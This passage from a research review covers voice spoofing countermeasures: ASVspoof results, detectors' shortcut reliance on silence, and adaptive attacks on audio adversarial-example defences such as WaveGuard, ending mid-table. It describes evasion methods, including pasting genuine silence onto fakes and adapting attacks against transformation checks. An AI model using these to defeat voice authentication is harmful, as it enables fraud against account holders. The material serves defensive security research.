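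Combining the entries helped only partly. The organisers merged all sixteen systems and set the weights using the test answers, which no real operator could do. The merged system made no errors on known attacks but still had an EER of about 5% on S10. People also found S10 hard, but in a separate experiment it was the only attack on which automatic detectors did not beat 100 native English listeners.

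Scoring each attack separately also made the entrants' error rates look lower. When the organisers recomputed the EERs with one threshold for all ten attacks, as any deployed system would need, the EERs rose by 65% on average.

### Later features and S10

Within about a year, researchers had cut the S10 error to 1.065% using constant Q cepstral coefficients (CQCCs). These features separate low frequencies more finely and track high frequencies more closely in time than the usual analysis does. With a simple Gaussian mixture model, they gave an EER of 0.048% on known attacks and 0.255% across all ten attacks.

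Most other new detectors did not improve similarly. Two systems with no errors on the other nine attacks had EERs of 28% and 33% on S10, and another had an EER of 51%, which is no better than guessing. The CQCC result also came after the organisers had published the S10 recordings and reported how hard they were to detect. It shows that a detector can catch S10, but catching it unseen would have been stronger evidence.

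Paul, Sahidullah and Saha (2019), in *Generalization of Spoofing Countermeasures*, tested how far the improvement depended on the training attacks. They trained CQCC detectors on the 2015 data three times: with all five attacks, with voice conversion only, and with speech synthesis only. Using features that track how the sound changes over time, they obtained these EERs:

| Training attacks | S1 (conversion) | S3 (synthesis) | S10 (synthesis) | Average over ten |
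|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.94% | 0.44% |
| Conversion only | 0.01% | 4.17% | 0.72% | 1.52% |
| Synthesis only | 26.59% | 0.01% | 35.20% | 9.24% |

S10 is a speech synthesiser, yet a detector trained only on speech synthesis was almost unable to detect it, while one trained only on voice conversion did slightly better than one trained on everything. An attack's official category was therefore a poor guide to which training data would help detect it. Training on voice conversion may have helped because one of those attacks, S1, also joins selected frames of the victim's speech, although it then passes them through a vocoder.

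The experiment also weakens the idea that a familiar vocoder protects a detector. S1 shares the STRAIGHT vocoder with S3 and S4, but its EER still rose from 0.02% to 26.59% when the detector trained only on those two attacks, which are the same program with different amounts of data. The variety of the five training attacks probably contributed as much as the shared vocoder to the detectors' easy success on S6 to S9 in the competition.

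### Replay through unfamiliar devices

Detectors trained on the 2015 attacks did little or no better than chance against replay. Paul and colleagues tested them on recordings from BTAS 2016, a separate competition that included replayed speech, and found average EERs between 46% and 50% on replayed genuine speech. A replay contains the victim's real voice, so detectors can't catch it by looking for traces of synthesis.

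They also trained detectors on the BTAS recordings. With CQCCs, the EER was at most 0.04% on each of the eight kinds of attack present in training. Two other attacks involved an iPhone 6S that was absent from training, and the EER was 7.56% on one and zero on the other. With older features, the EERs on the same two attacks were 17.87% and 10.85%. A single new phone could thus raise the EER a lot or not at all, depending on the other equipment and the detector.

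In another run, Paul and colleagues removed replays of genuine speech from training but kept replays of synthetic and converted speech. The EER rose to 48.79% and 43.96% on two attacks that used phones, but only to 7.20% and 0.43% on two that used a laptop. They attribute the losses to how closely replayed speech resembles genuine speech. The devices also seem to matter, because the synthetic and converted replays left in training had all gone through the laptop set-ups. However, one of the iPhone 6S attacks, which used only phones, had an EER of just 10.02%, so the device can't be the only factor.

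ASVspoof 2017 focused on this problem, because many combinations of room, playback device and recording device in the test did not appear in training. Nautsch, Wang and colleagues (2021) report in the journal article *ASVspoof 2019* that the ten best entries in 2017 had substantially higher EERs than the ten best in the 2019 replay test. They caution against reading the lower 2019 EERs as progress, because the 2017 recordings contained background noise from the original speech collection, which the simulated 2019 recordings lacked.

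The causes of the 2017 results are also hard to separate. In *Voice Biometric System Security*, Chettri analysed several countermeasures on the 2017 data and found it difficult to account for the effects of the room, the playback device and the recording device, and their interactions. The 2017 results are good evidence that replay detectors struggle with new conditions, but they offer little help in predicting which new loudspeaker will defeat a given detector.

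### A17 and the best systems of 2019

In 2019 the organisers used 17 synthesis and conversion systems. Six supplied the training data, and the test contained two of those six and eleven new ones. The best entry, from team T05, had an EER of 0.22% across all the test attacks combined. The hardest attack for every leading entry to detect was A17, a voice conversion system that modifies the waveform of a recording directly.

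Nautsch and colleagues report the damage in t-DCF, which combines the errors of the countermeasure and the verifier. On their scale, 1 is the score of a countermeasure that accepts everything or rejects everything, whichever scores lower.

| System | EER, all attacks | t-DCF, all attacks | t-DCF, A17 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| T05 | 0.22% | 0.069 | 0.442 |
| T45 | 1.86% | 0.110 | 0.778 |
| T60 | 2.64% | 0.133 | 0.880 |
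| T24 | 3.45% | 0.152 | 0.855 |
| T50 | 3.56% | 0.167 | 0.847 |
| Baseline with evenly spaced frequency bands | 8.09% | 0.261 | 0.657 |
| Baseline with CQCCs | 9.57% | 0.284 | 0.990 |
| Perfect countermeasure | 0% | 0.063 | 0.422 |

T05 removed about 97% of the cost that a countermeasure could have removed on A17, although its cost on that attack was more than six times its cost overall. A perfect countermeasure's cost rises by a slightly larger factor. The t-DCF formula implies that A17 fooled the verifier less often than the attacks did as a group, which leaves a countermeasure less to contribute and makes the verifier's own errors a larger share of the total.

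The other leading entries did fail on A17. T45, in second place, removed 95% of the avoidable cost over all attacks but only 38% on A17. One of the organisers' two simple baselines did better on A17 than four of the five best entries, much as System A had overtaken System D in 2015.

The CQCC baseline is the more useful of the two for forecasting. CQCC features had worked well against S10, the hardest attack of one edition, but the detector that used them was almost worthless against A17, the hardest attack of the next.

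Nautsch and colleagues also sorted the attacks by what was new about them. Synthesis and conversion systems have two main components, an acoustic model that determines how the speech should sound and a waveform generator that produces the audio. The organisers called an attack "varied" if one component also appeared in a training attack, and "unknown" if both were new. The varied attacks were the hardest to detect. The five best entries did about as well on the unknown attacks as on the known ones, and sometimes better.

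Nautsch and colleagues conclude that detectors overfit, and that a slight adjustment to a familiar attack might be enough to defeat them. They may well be right, but this comparison is weak evidence for their conclusion, because one attack, A17, accounts for most of the detectors' difficulty with varied attacks.

A17 and another conversion system, A18, were still hard to detect two years later. For the 2021 edition, the organisers reused the 13 test attacks and sent the speech through telephone and internet-call systems. Liu and colleagues found that, among the ten best entries, the median t-DCF for A18 was about 0.4 without transmission and over 0.8 after a call through the public telephone network. The best entry's overall EER was only 1.32%, so the average again hid how hard some attacks were to detect.

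### From simulated rooms to real ones

For the replay part of the 2019 edition, the organisers simulated the rooms and playback equipment in software. The test also included a small hidden set of real replays, recorded in three rooms, which did not count towards the ranking. Entrants had no real replays in their training data.

| System | EER on simulated replay | EER on real replay |
|---|---|---|
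| T28 | 0.39% | 30.74% |
| T45 | 0.54% | 20.02% |
| T44 | 0.59% | 33.66% |
| T10 | 0.66% | 32.04% |
| T24 | 0.77% | 31.67% |
| Baseline with CQCCs | 11.04% | 12.73% |

The baseline was the worst detector in this table on simulated rooms and the best on real ones. T28's best single network had an EER of 0.52% on simulated replay and 19.68% on real replay. Combining networks lowered the simulated EER by a fraction of a point but raised the real one by 11 points. Nautsch and colleagues suspect that the detectors overfitted to the simulation or handled background noise poorly, since simulated and real results agreed better for the quieter rooms.

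The organisers made this mismatch the official test in 2021, using nine real rooms with three microphones at each of six positions. A high-quality loudspeaker played the genuine speech in place of live talkers. In the workshop version of *ASVspoof 2021*, Yamagishi, Wang and colleagues (2021) list an EER of 24.25% for the best entry and between 38.07% and 48.60% for the four baselines. The CQCC detector was again the best baseline, but it had lost the steadiness it showed in 2019.

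During the six weeks before the final, teams could submit scores on a sample of the test recordings and see the results, but this did not close the gap. The best t-DCF fell from about 1.0 to about 0.7 in the first ten days and then stopped improving.

In the real rooms, Liu and colleagues found that replays were harder to detect when the attacker had a better microphone or loudspeaker, or had recorded the victim from closer up. Each of these reduces the distortion that detectors use to identify replays. Room size made no substantial difference.

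The 2021 test contained a hidden set of simulated replays, which the organisers made with the 2019 software and measurements from the real rooms. Detectors trained on simulated speech did worse on these than on the real replays, although their training should have made the simulated ones easier. Four of the ten best entries had a t-DCF above 0.99. The two kinds of simulated recording therefore differed enough that what a detector learned from one did not carry over to the other.

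### MaryTTS returns in ASVspoof 5

The 2024 edition used eight attacks for training, eight for tuning and sixteen for the test, with no overlap between the three sets. Under the closed condition, MaryTTS (attack A19) was again the hardest to detect, both for stand-alone detectors and for systems that included a verifier. The easiest attacks for stand-alone detectors, A21 and A29, were recent zero-shot synthesisers, which clone a voice from a short sample without further training. Wang and colleagues conclude that success against advanced attacks does not guarantee success against older technology.

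Two of the five best teams in the closed condition added speech they had passed through vocoders to their training data. This is a sensible way to prepare for new synthesisers, but it may also have taught the detectors to rely on vocoder traces, which joined recordings lack. The order of the top three systems also changed from one attack to the next.

Under the open condition, A19 was among the easiest attacks. The hardest was A28, with a minDCF of 0.33. It used YourTTS, a zero-shot synthesiser published in 2022 that anyone could download pre-trained with a free toolkit. With the weights used in ASVspoof 5, a detector would have the same minDCF if it accepted a third of the fakes and rejected no genuine speakers, or if it rejected about 17% of genuine speakers and accepted no fakes.

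Both conditions used the same test recordings and differed only in the detectors and their training data, yet MaryTTS moved from one end of the list to the other. How hard an attack is to detect therefore depends on the detector and its training data. A plausible reason for the shift is that a foundation model was trained on so much natural speech that the joins between fragments stand out, whereas a detector trained only on the supplied data has learned little about how natural joins sound.

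### What "unseen" meant

The organisers labelled an attack as unseen when its program was missing from the training data, but that label alone did little to predict whether detectors would fail. The best detectors did well against S6 to S9 and against the 2019 attacks with two new components, although all of these were new programs.

A new way of making the waveform was a better warning sign that detectors would fail. S10 and A19 joined pieces of recordings and A17 modified a recording directly, all without the vocoder that many other attacks use. But in the 2021 deepfake task, which used compressed speech from several sources, attacks with neural vocoders were harder to detect than attacks that joined recordings. A conclusion in 2015 that joined recordings were the main danger would have held in the closed condition of ASVspoof 5 in 2024, but not in the open condition, where YourTTS was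 another exception.

A new device had mixed effects in the BTAS experiments and little effect in 2021. The practice recordings that year omitted one of the rooms where the victim was recorded, one of the rooms where the system listened, and the best of the three loudspeakers, yet results in the final were only slightly worse. The large losses in replay detection came from the move between simulated and real recordings, which changed the genuine speech as well as the attacks, so they can't be attributed to unfamiliar attacks alone.

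In all the large drops, the cue that a detector had learned was missing or altered in the new recordings. This explains the drops but is hard to use for forecasting, because finding out which cue a detector relies on usually takes the very recordings that defeat it. In the 2020 experiment with a detector of adversarial examples, an unfamiliar verifier did little harm to the detector's performance, but an unfamiliar method of computing the adversarial change could make the detector almost useless. There too, the number of new things in the test mattered less than whether the new attack still left the trace that the detector had learned to find.

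## How much of the failure came from the test data

The cue a detector relies on can stop working because the attack is new, because the genuine speech is new, or because the cue was an accident of the old recordings. Only the first kind of failure is direct evidence of how an adversarial defence will cope with new attacks. *A Spoofing Benchmark for the 2018 Voice Conversion Challenge* (2018) warned early on that countermeasures overfit so easily to particular data that their results on other data could be arbitrarily bad.

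### Zeros and silence

In the 2017 replay data, some genuine files began with a run of samples that were exactly zero, and the replayed files did not. A microphone in a real room always picks up a little noise, so exact zeros come from software. A detector could score well by checking the start of each file, without learning anything about loudspeakers. The anomaly was discovered after the competition, and the organisers released a corrected version of the data.

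The 2019 recordings of synthetic and converted speech contained a subtler giveaway. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* that genuine recordings had much longer silences at the start and end than most of the fakes. Developers of speech synthesisers usually cut silence from their training recordings, so the software produces speech that starts at once. Voice conversion, however, keeps the pauses of the recording it converts.

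A small network trained only on the length of each recording's opening silence had an EER of 15.12% on the 2019 test. On the development set, whose attacks all appeared in training, its EER was 31.09%. The network did better on the test set, where most attacks were unfamiliar, because more of them were synthesisers that left out the silence.

They then removed the silence from the recordings given to full detectors. One network's EER rose from 7.35% on the original test to 35.32% when they trimmed the silence from the test recordings alone. Three networks trained and tested on whole recordings had EERs between 5.9% and 8.3%. With trimmed recordings or random excerpts, neither of which reliably includes the silence, the EERs were between 19% and 29%. The EER of RawNet2, one of the organisers' baselines for 2021, rose from 3.61% to 15.50%.

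These increases somewhat overstate the effect of the shortcut, because silence also contains legitimate evidence of whether speech is real. A recorded pause has faint background noise and breathing that a synthesiser may reproduce badly. Müller and colleagues object only to the uneven length of the silences.

### What the silence concealed

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, measured silence as a share of each recording and used that share as the only detection score. The results by type of attack on the 2019 test are lopsided:

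| Attacks in the 2019 test | EER from the share of silence alone |
|---|---|
| Nine synthesisers absent from training | 0.20% to 5.33% |
| One synthesiser present in training | 7.89% |
| Two conversion systems absent from training (A17 and A18) | 47.3% and 46.3% |
| One conversion system present in training | 46.1% |

Nine of the eleven unfamiliar attacks were therefore easy to detect without analysing any speech. The other two were A17, the hardest attack for the leading entries that year, and A18, which was still hard to detect in 2021. The leading entries may have done so well on most new attacks and so badly on A17 because they used silence, but these results don't prove it.

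Zhang and colleagues also retrained three neural detectors on recordings from which they had removed the silence.

| Detector | Familiar attacks, silence kept | Test attacks, silence kept | Familiar attacks, silence removed | Test attacks, silence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENet | 0.55% | 1.14% | 3.26% | 20.1% |
| LCNN | 0.94% | 6.76% | 13.3% | 26.4% |
| AASIST | 0.47% | 1.59% | 1.34% | 21.0% |

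AASIST is the clearest case. Without silence, it could still detect the attacks it had trained on, but its EER on the test attacks rose about sixteenfold. Its reliance on silence had hidden a weakness against new attacks, so correcting the dataset makes the record on unseen attacks look worse.

How much worse the detectors do depends on how the silence is trimmed. Zhang and colleagues' software also cut pauses inside sentences and joined what remained, which disturbs the rhythm of the speech. With a coarser setting that left more silence in place, SENet's test EER fell from 20.1% to 8.73%, but AASIST's was still 17.5%.

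The organisers ran a similar check in 2021 by including recordings without non-speech intervals in the test data for all three tasks, without telling entrants. Liu and colleagues report that the ten best detectors did substantially worse on these recordings in both tasks with synthetic and converted speech, and that the loss was greater for synthesis than for conversion. Detectors also did worse on replays without these intervals. Since replaying a recording does not change its length, the detectors must have used what the intervals contained, such as room noise, which may be a legitimate cue.

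### Planting a shortcut on purpose

In *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures* (2023), Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues added a giveaway to the 2019 data to test how much it could affect a detector's results. They altered only the genuine files or only the fakes, for instance by compressing them to MP3 and decoding them again. In some runs they altered the same class in training and in the test, so the giveaway still indicated the right class. In others they altered genuine files in training and fakes in the test, or the reverse, so it indicated the wrong one.

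The simplest of their detectors, a Gaussian mixture model, had an EER of 7.92% on the original data. With the planted cues it had these EERs:

| Alteration | Cue still true in the test | Cue reversed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 0.00% | 97.85% to 99.99% |
| White noise | 0.00% to 0.01% | 99.98% to 99.99% |
| Non-speech replaced by zeros | 0.57% to 2.40% | 81.67% to 90.53% |
| Telephone-style rounding of samples (μ-law) | 0.38% to 0.41% | 78.79% to 82.02% |
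| Change of loudness | 7.61% to 7.83% | 8.44% to 9.00% |

An EER near 100% means that the detector gives almost every fake a higher score than almost every genuine recording. The attacks and speakers were the same in every run, so a detector can go from perfect to perfectly wrong without meeting a new attack. An EER of 0% is equally uninformative about whether the detector has learned anything about synthesis. (The same would be true of a detector of adversarial examples if its makers had saved the altered files in a different format from the clean ones.)

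Planted cues are cleaner than accidental ones, so this experiment gives an upper limit on the effect. Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, looked for accidental cues in the unaltered 2019 data. For each recording, they estimated how strongly its share of non-speech, and separately its noise level, suggested that it was genuine. They then used a regression to measure how much each estimate explained the detector's score after controlling for the true label, the speaker and the attack. For an AASIST detector, the coefficient on genuine speech was 3.89 for non-speech and −0.18 for noise, so non-speech influenced the scores even when nobody had planted it.

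Speaker verification test data also contains shortcuts. Sahidullah and colleagues tested one verifier on VoxCeleb, a large collection of celebrity speech from YouTube. Its EER was 0.11% when the matching pairs came from the same recording and the non-matching pairs differed in gender and country. The EER rose to 2.63% when the matching pairs came from different recordings and the non-matching pairs shared gender and country. In the easier test, the verifier could match microphones and backgrounds instead of voices.

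### New fakes and new genuine speech in 2021

The 2021 deepfake task had the largest sudden drop in detector performance in the record. On the progress set, which entrants could use for practice before the final, 23 of 33 detectors had EERs below 10%, and the best was below 1%. On the evaluation set, every detector had an EER above 15%.

The progress set came from the 2019 ASVspoof recordings. The evaluation set added material from the 2018 and 2020 Voice Conversion Challenges, separate contests in which teams build conversion software. This material brought in 26 new speakers and many new attacks, raising the task's total to more than 100 attack algorithms. Anyone who saw only the headline scores would probably have blamed the new algorithms for the failure.

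Liu and colleagues separated the causes by recomputing the EERs with genuine and fake recordings from different sources. The table lists the three best entries and RawNet2, the best baseline. "VCC" refers to the conversion contests.

| Genuine speech from | Fakes from | T23 | T20 | T08 | RawNet2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 2019 | 0.33% | 2.41% | 3.75% | 6.21% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | VCC 2018 and 2020 | 0.60% | 1.98% | 2.78% | 3.09% |
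| VCC 2020 | All sources | 16.98% | 19.77% | 21.55% | 31.48% |
| VCC 2018 | All sources | 23.39% | 27.64% | 31.03% | 34.44% |
| All sources | All sources | 15.63% | 16.04% | 18.29% | 22.38% |

With familiar genuine speech, replacing the old fakes with new ones raised the EER of T23, the top system, by only 0.27 percentage points. For the other three detectors in the table, the new fakes were easier to detect than the old ones. On the full set of fakes, T23's EER was 0.55% with familiar genuine speech and 23.39% with genuine speech from the 2018 contest.

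The detectors failed because they gave genuine recordings from the conversion contests consistently lower scores than genuine recordings from ASVspoof 2019. Fakes received similar scores whatever their source. Some genuine contest recordings therefore scored in the same range as the fakes, and no threshold could separate the two. A bank that kept its old threshold would have turned away many real customers, but would not have let in many more fakes.

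Silence was probably part of the reason. Liu and colleagues tested a score based only on the share of non-speech in each recording. It separated genuine ASVspoof recordings from genuine 2018 contest recordings with an EER of 11.90%, although both are real speech. It also separated genuine ASVspoof speech from the new fakes (9.19%) better than from the old ones (24.98%), as most of the detectors did. Liu and colleagues therefore suspect that the detectors had partly learned to recognise the silences in ASVspoof's genuine speech.

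That suspicion also weakens T23's good result of 0.60% in the table. A detector that accepts whatever sounds like an ASVspoof studio recording would reject the new fakes simply because they came from somewhere else, even if it could not spot the traces of new conversion software. A fair test of the new attacks would use genuine speech from the same source as the fakes. In that comparison the type of attack did matter, and neural vocoders were harder to detect than older methods.

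So the table rules out one explanation, that fakes by themselves caused the collapse, but it does not clear the detectors on unseen attacks.

### Nine kinds of genuine speech

*Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (Kwok, Yip and colleagues, 2025) varied genuine speech and fakes separately on a larger scale. It paired nine kinds of genuine speech with the output of 164 synthesisers and computed an EER for every pair. This gives each synthesiser the same weight, whereas pooling the scores gives more weight to those with more recordings. All three detectors used the foundation model wav2vec 2.0 and the ASVspoof 2019 data.

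| Genuine speech | Average EER over 164 synthesisers | EER on the worst synthesiser |
|---|---|---|
| VCTK, clean read sentences | 1% | 40% |
| Storybooks, clean | 5% | 85% |
| Storybooks, noisy or accented | 8% | 86% |
| Meetings, headset microphone | 11% | 95% |
| Celebrity interviews (two collections) | 20% and 22% | 98% |

These are the figures for one detector. The other two also had low averages on VCTK, and their highest averages were on interviews or on meetings recorded from a distance. The 2019 organisers took their genuine speech from VCTK, so a detector that had learned what VCTK sounds like would have a low average there, as one would expect. Kwok and colleagues point out that interviews can be fast and that people often record them in noisy public places.

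The last column shows that the fakes also contributed to the failure. Even with VCTK as the genuine speech, the hardest synthesiser to detect produced EERs of 31% to 45%, depending on the detector. Unfamiliar genuine speech makes the average much worse, but an attacker who can choose among synthesisers does not need it. These worst-case results matter more to the forecast than the averages do, because an attacker on an adversarial defence also chooses the weakest point.

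### Harder fakes or different ones

Fakes improve every year, so falling scores could also mean that the task itself has become harder. Müller, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Harder or Different?*, proposed a way to check. Write E(A→B) for the EER of a detector after training on collection A and testing on collection B. The loss from moving from the 2019 data to the 2021 data then splits into two parts:

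E(2019→2021) − E(2019→2019) = [E(2021→2021) − E(2019→2019)] + [E(2019→2021) − E(2021→2021)]

The first bracket measures how much harder the new data are for a detector that trains on them. If detectors trained on the 2021 data do as well there as 2019 detectors did on their own data, this part is zero. The remainder is the cost of having trained on the wrong data. In percentage points of EER, the deepfake data of 2021 gave this split:

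| Detector | Total loss | Harder | Different |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN | 26.6 | 1.7 | 25.0 |
| RawNet2 | 18.1 | −2.2 | 20.3 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 14.2 | 0.1 | 14.0 |
| Whisper | 15.2 | 0.1 | 15.1 |

The 2021 data were slightly easier for RawNet2 once it had trained on them. On In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake recordings of 58 public figures from social media and video sites, the losses ran from 30 to 78 points, and again none of the loss came from harder data. The method can detect harder data. When Müller and colleagues cut the 2019 test recordings to a quarter of a second, RawNet2 lost 33.4 points, and 30.4 of those points came from harder data.

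The silence at the start and end of every recording had been removed, so the silence shortcut cannot explain the result. Other properties of the collection must also fail to transfer.

The split is limited as evidence about attacks because it treats each collection as a whole. "Different" therefore covers new genuine speech as well as new fakes, and Liu and colleagues' table suggests that genuine speech accounted for most of the difference in 2021. The split may also understate hardness. Müller and colleagues randomly divided each collection into 80% for training and 20% for testing, so a detector trained on the 2021 data was probably tested on the same attacks and recording conditions. Any giveaway peculiar to those data would have made the task look easy. Still, the result supports the conclusions that a detector trained on suitable examples could have caught most of these fakes and that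 larger networks alone would not have closed the gap.

### Silence in a foundation model

Most of these experiments used detectors that are now old. In *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (November 2026), Elabid and Arar checked whether the silence shortcut survives in WavLM Base, a modern model pre-trained on 960 hours of speech. They left the model unchanged and trained a small classifier on the output of each of its twelve layers, using the 2019 ASVspoof data with and without the opening and closing silence.

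Trimming only the test recordings raised the EER at every layer, by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points. When the classifiers were trained on trimmed recordings, trimming the test recordings raised it by only 0.1 to 4.1 points. Pre-training the model on a lot of natural speech did not stop the classifiers from using silence, because the model's output still encoded how long the silence was, and using it helped the classifiers fit the training data.

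Elabid and Arar also tested the classifiers on In-the-Wild, where fakes tend to open with longer silences than genuine speech, the reverse of the 2019 test. The median opening silence in the 2019 test was 0.77 seconds for genuine speech and 0.05 seconds for fakes. The In-the-Wild medians were zero for genuine speech and 0.24 seconds for fakes. A simple classifier that used only silence had an EER of 18.8% or 23.4% on the 2019 test, depending on the definition of silence, and between 49% and 58% on In-the-Wild.

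At the fourth layer, which did best on In-the-Wild, the results were:

| Training recordings | Test recordings | EER on the 2019 test | EER on In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrimmed | Untrimmed | 1.48% | 18.26% |
| Untrimmed | Trimmed | 7.75% | 17.63% |
| Trimmed | Untrimmed | 5.37% | 16.93% |
| Trimmed | Trimmed | 5.99% | 15.08% |

Trimming silence narrows the gap between the 2019 test and In-the-Wild from 16.8 points to 9.1. By this rough estimate, silence accounts for a little under half of the gap. More of the narrowing comes from the 2019 score getting worse than from the In-the-Wild score getting better, and the In-the-Wild improvement is small enough that the choice of speakers could have produced it. The estimate covers only one layer of one model. Trimming also did not remove the cue entirely, since a classifier using only the leftover silence still had an EER of about 33% to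 36% on the 2019 test.

The remaining gap of nine points includes new attacks, new speakers and new recording conditions, and this experiment cannot divide it further.

*An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) also identifies the non-speech parts of recordings as the dominant shortcut in standard collections. Trimming them during training made detectors rely less on the shortcut but considerably worsened their overall performance. Merging several collections did not remove the problem by itself.

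### An attacker can take the shortcut away

Even if these failures were the organisers' mistakes, they matter for security, because a detector that relies on a shortcut is insecure if an attacker can change the cue. Silence is one of the easiest things in a recording to change. Liu and colleagues make this point about non-speech in general, since an attacker can cut it out.

Zhang and colleagues did the opposite, attaching silences from the start and end of genuine training recordings to the fakes in the 2019 test. In a cruder version they attached quiet white noise. They did not alter the fake speech.

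| Detector | Original fakes | With genuine silence | With white noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SENet | 1.14% | 23.05% | 2.90% |
| LCNN | 6.76% | 25.37% | 9.30% |
| AASIST | 1.59% | 15.88% | 12.59% |

SENet had the lowest EER of the three on the original test, but its EER rose the most under the silence attack. Its good score came partly from the cue that the attack removed.

This attack falls between unseen and adaptive attacks. The attacker has to know or guess that detectors rely on silence, but doesn't need a copy of the detector, queries to it or any calculation for each recording. It can also happen by accident, because developers may give a new synthesiser natural pauses to make its speech sound better. Zhang and colleagues found that fakes from the synthesiser Tacotron 2 had about as much silence as genuine speech in another collection, but much less in the 2019 data.

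Repairs have had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on the silences and another on the speech below 1 kHz, then averaged the two models' scores. Under the attack with genuine silence, this lowered SENet's EER from 23.05% to 16.04% but raised LCNN's from 25.37% to 29.37%.

Unfamiliar genuine speech is different because an attacker cannot control how a bank's customers sound or which phones they use. The detector's errors first harm the customers it rejects. If the bank then lowers the threshold to let them through, this also weakens security, because the detector accepts more fakes.

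## How defences for speech recognition held up under stronger tests

Carlini and Wagner's 2018 attack on DeepSpeech requires full access to the recogniser, whereas an attacker who pastes silence onto a fake needs only a guess about the countermeasure. Researchers designed the first defences for speech recognition with the DeepSpeech attack in mind, and several teams also adapted it to get around their own defence. The results of those tests depended heavily on how well the teams adapted the attack.

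### Checking part of a recording against the whole

If a recogniser receives only the first half of an ordinary recording, it produces roughly the first half of the full transcript. An attacker, however, computes the change for the whole recording, so cutting the recording short may destroy the hidden sentence. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, turned this into a test with three steps:

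1. Transcribe the whole recording.
2. Transcribe only the opening part, for example the first half.
3. Compare the second transcript with an equally long stretch from the start of the first, and flag the recording if they differ too much.

The speech recogniser transcribed one ordinary recording as "then good bye said the rats and they went home", and its first half alone as "then good bye said the raps". For a recording with the hidden sentence "this is an adversarial example", it transcribed the first half as "thes on adequate".

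Yang and colleagues scored the check by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random adversarial recording as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, it scored 0.93 on one speech collection and 0.94 on another. It also caught every example they tried from CommanderSong, an attack that hides commands in pop songs. A small neural network trained to spot adversarial recordings scored only 0.65 and 0.71. The check needs no adversarial examples for training, so it could not have overfitted to a list of attacks as the ASVspoof detectors did.

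The same researchers tested simple audio transformations, first against a fixed attack on single-word commands and then against an adaptive version of Carlini and Wagner's attack on sentences.

| Transformation | Fixed attack succeeds (words) | Adaptive attack succeeds (sentences, two collections) | Loudness of the adaptive change relative to the speech, in decibels (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | | −36 dB (attack not adapted) |
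| Halving the sampling rate and restoring it | 3.2% | 92%, 90% | −21 dB |
| Rounding samples to multiples of 256 | 2.1% | 98%, 100% | −11 dB, −9 dB |
| Median smoothing | 2.7% | 98%, 96% | about −23.5 dB |

All three transformations failed, but the attack needed a much louder change to the audio to defeat rounding. At −9 to −11 dB, the peak amplitude of that change is roughly a third of the speech's peak. Yang and colleagues call the increase small enough for listeners to ignore, but the loudest level they describe as tolerable is −15 dB.

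Yang and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks on their own check. Altering only the opening of the recording worked on 2% of 50 samples. Preparing the opening and the rest separately and then joining them failed. The third attack aimed to make both the whole recording and its opening produce the attacker's intended words. When the attacker knew where the check would cut the recording, this attack lowered the AUC to 0.61 with transcripts compared word by word, and to 0.52 letter by letter. They then had the check cut the recording at a random point. Against an attacker who had prepared for three possible cuts, the AUC was 0.79 or 0.83, and they concluded that the random version appeared robust. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019), a paper about a different kind of attack, called the check "light-weight, simple and highly effective" against traditional attacks.

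Tramèr and colleagues distrusted the result because the test did not limit how much the attacker could change the recording. Without a limit, an attacker should always succeed eventually, if only by drowning out the speech, so a low success rate pointed to a fault in the attack. They rebuilt the third attack to handle cuts at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the recording, and ran it against the random version. Every adversarial example produced the target sentence and passed the check. The median size of the largest change rose from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536 steps, or by about 1 dB.

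The two teams had nearly the same idea for the attack, but only one made it work. Tramèr and colleagues could not identify the fault because Yang's team had not released its attack code, but they suspected the search program, which is complicated and hard to debug. A test with an adaptive attack can therefore be as misleading as a test with a fixed one. An ASVspoof-style test with unfamiliar attacks would not have exposed the weakness either, because the check had already detected two quite different attacks without training on them.

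### WaveGuard

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) used transformations to detect attacks, whereas Yang's team had used them to recover the original words. It flags a recording if the transcripts before and after a transformation differ by more than a set share of characters. A mild transformation tends to disrupt an attacker's change but usually has little effect on the transcript of ordinary speech.

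Hussain and colleagues tried five transformations. The three simple ones were lowering the sampling rate and then restoring it, rounding each sample to 6 bits, and turning down very high and very low frequencies. The other two rebuild the speech from a compact description. Mel inversion reduces the recording to its loudness in 80 frequency bands, spaced roughly as the ear separates them, and estimates a new waveform from those values. Linear predictive coding (LPC) describes each 25-millisecond stretch as a filter that imitates the vocal tract, then passes random noise through it to make new audio.

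The first tests of WaveGuard used four published attacks on 100 recordings. Two were by Qin and colleagues, one tuned to be inaudible and the other to survive playback in a room. Another was a single "universal" change that garbles almost any recording. WaveGuard's accuracy was 95% or higher on every targeted attack and between 83% and 92% on the universal one. None of the attacks was designed to get past WaveGuard.

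In the adaptive test, the attacker knew everything about WaveGuard, including the random numbers that LPC would use, and had to make both transcripts match the target sentence. Hussain and colleagues raised the limit on how much the attacker could change the audio until each transformation failed.

| Transformation | Accuracy on Carlini and Wagner's fixed attack | Limit on the change (of 32,768) | AUC under adaptive attack | Loudness of the change |
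|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 100% | 500 | 0.31 | −32.7 dB |
| Rounding | 98.5% | 500 | 0.11 | −36.7 dB |
| Filtering | 99.5% | 500 | 0.45 | −44.1 dB |
| Mel inversion | 100% | 500 | 0.97 | −29.4 dB |
| Mel inversion | | 1,000 | 0.92 | −23.5 dB |
| Mel inversion | | 4,000 | 0.48 | −15.1 dB |
| LPC | 100% | 500 | 0.94 | −29.4 dB |
| LPC | | 1,000 | 0.77 | −23.5 dB |
| LPC | | 4,000 | 0.21 | −16.7 dB |

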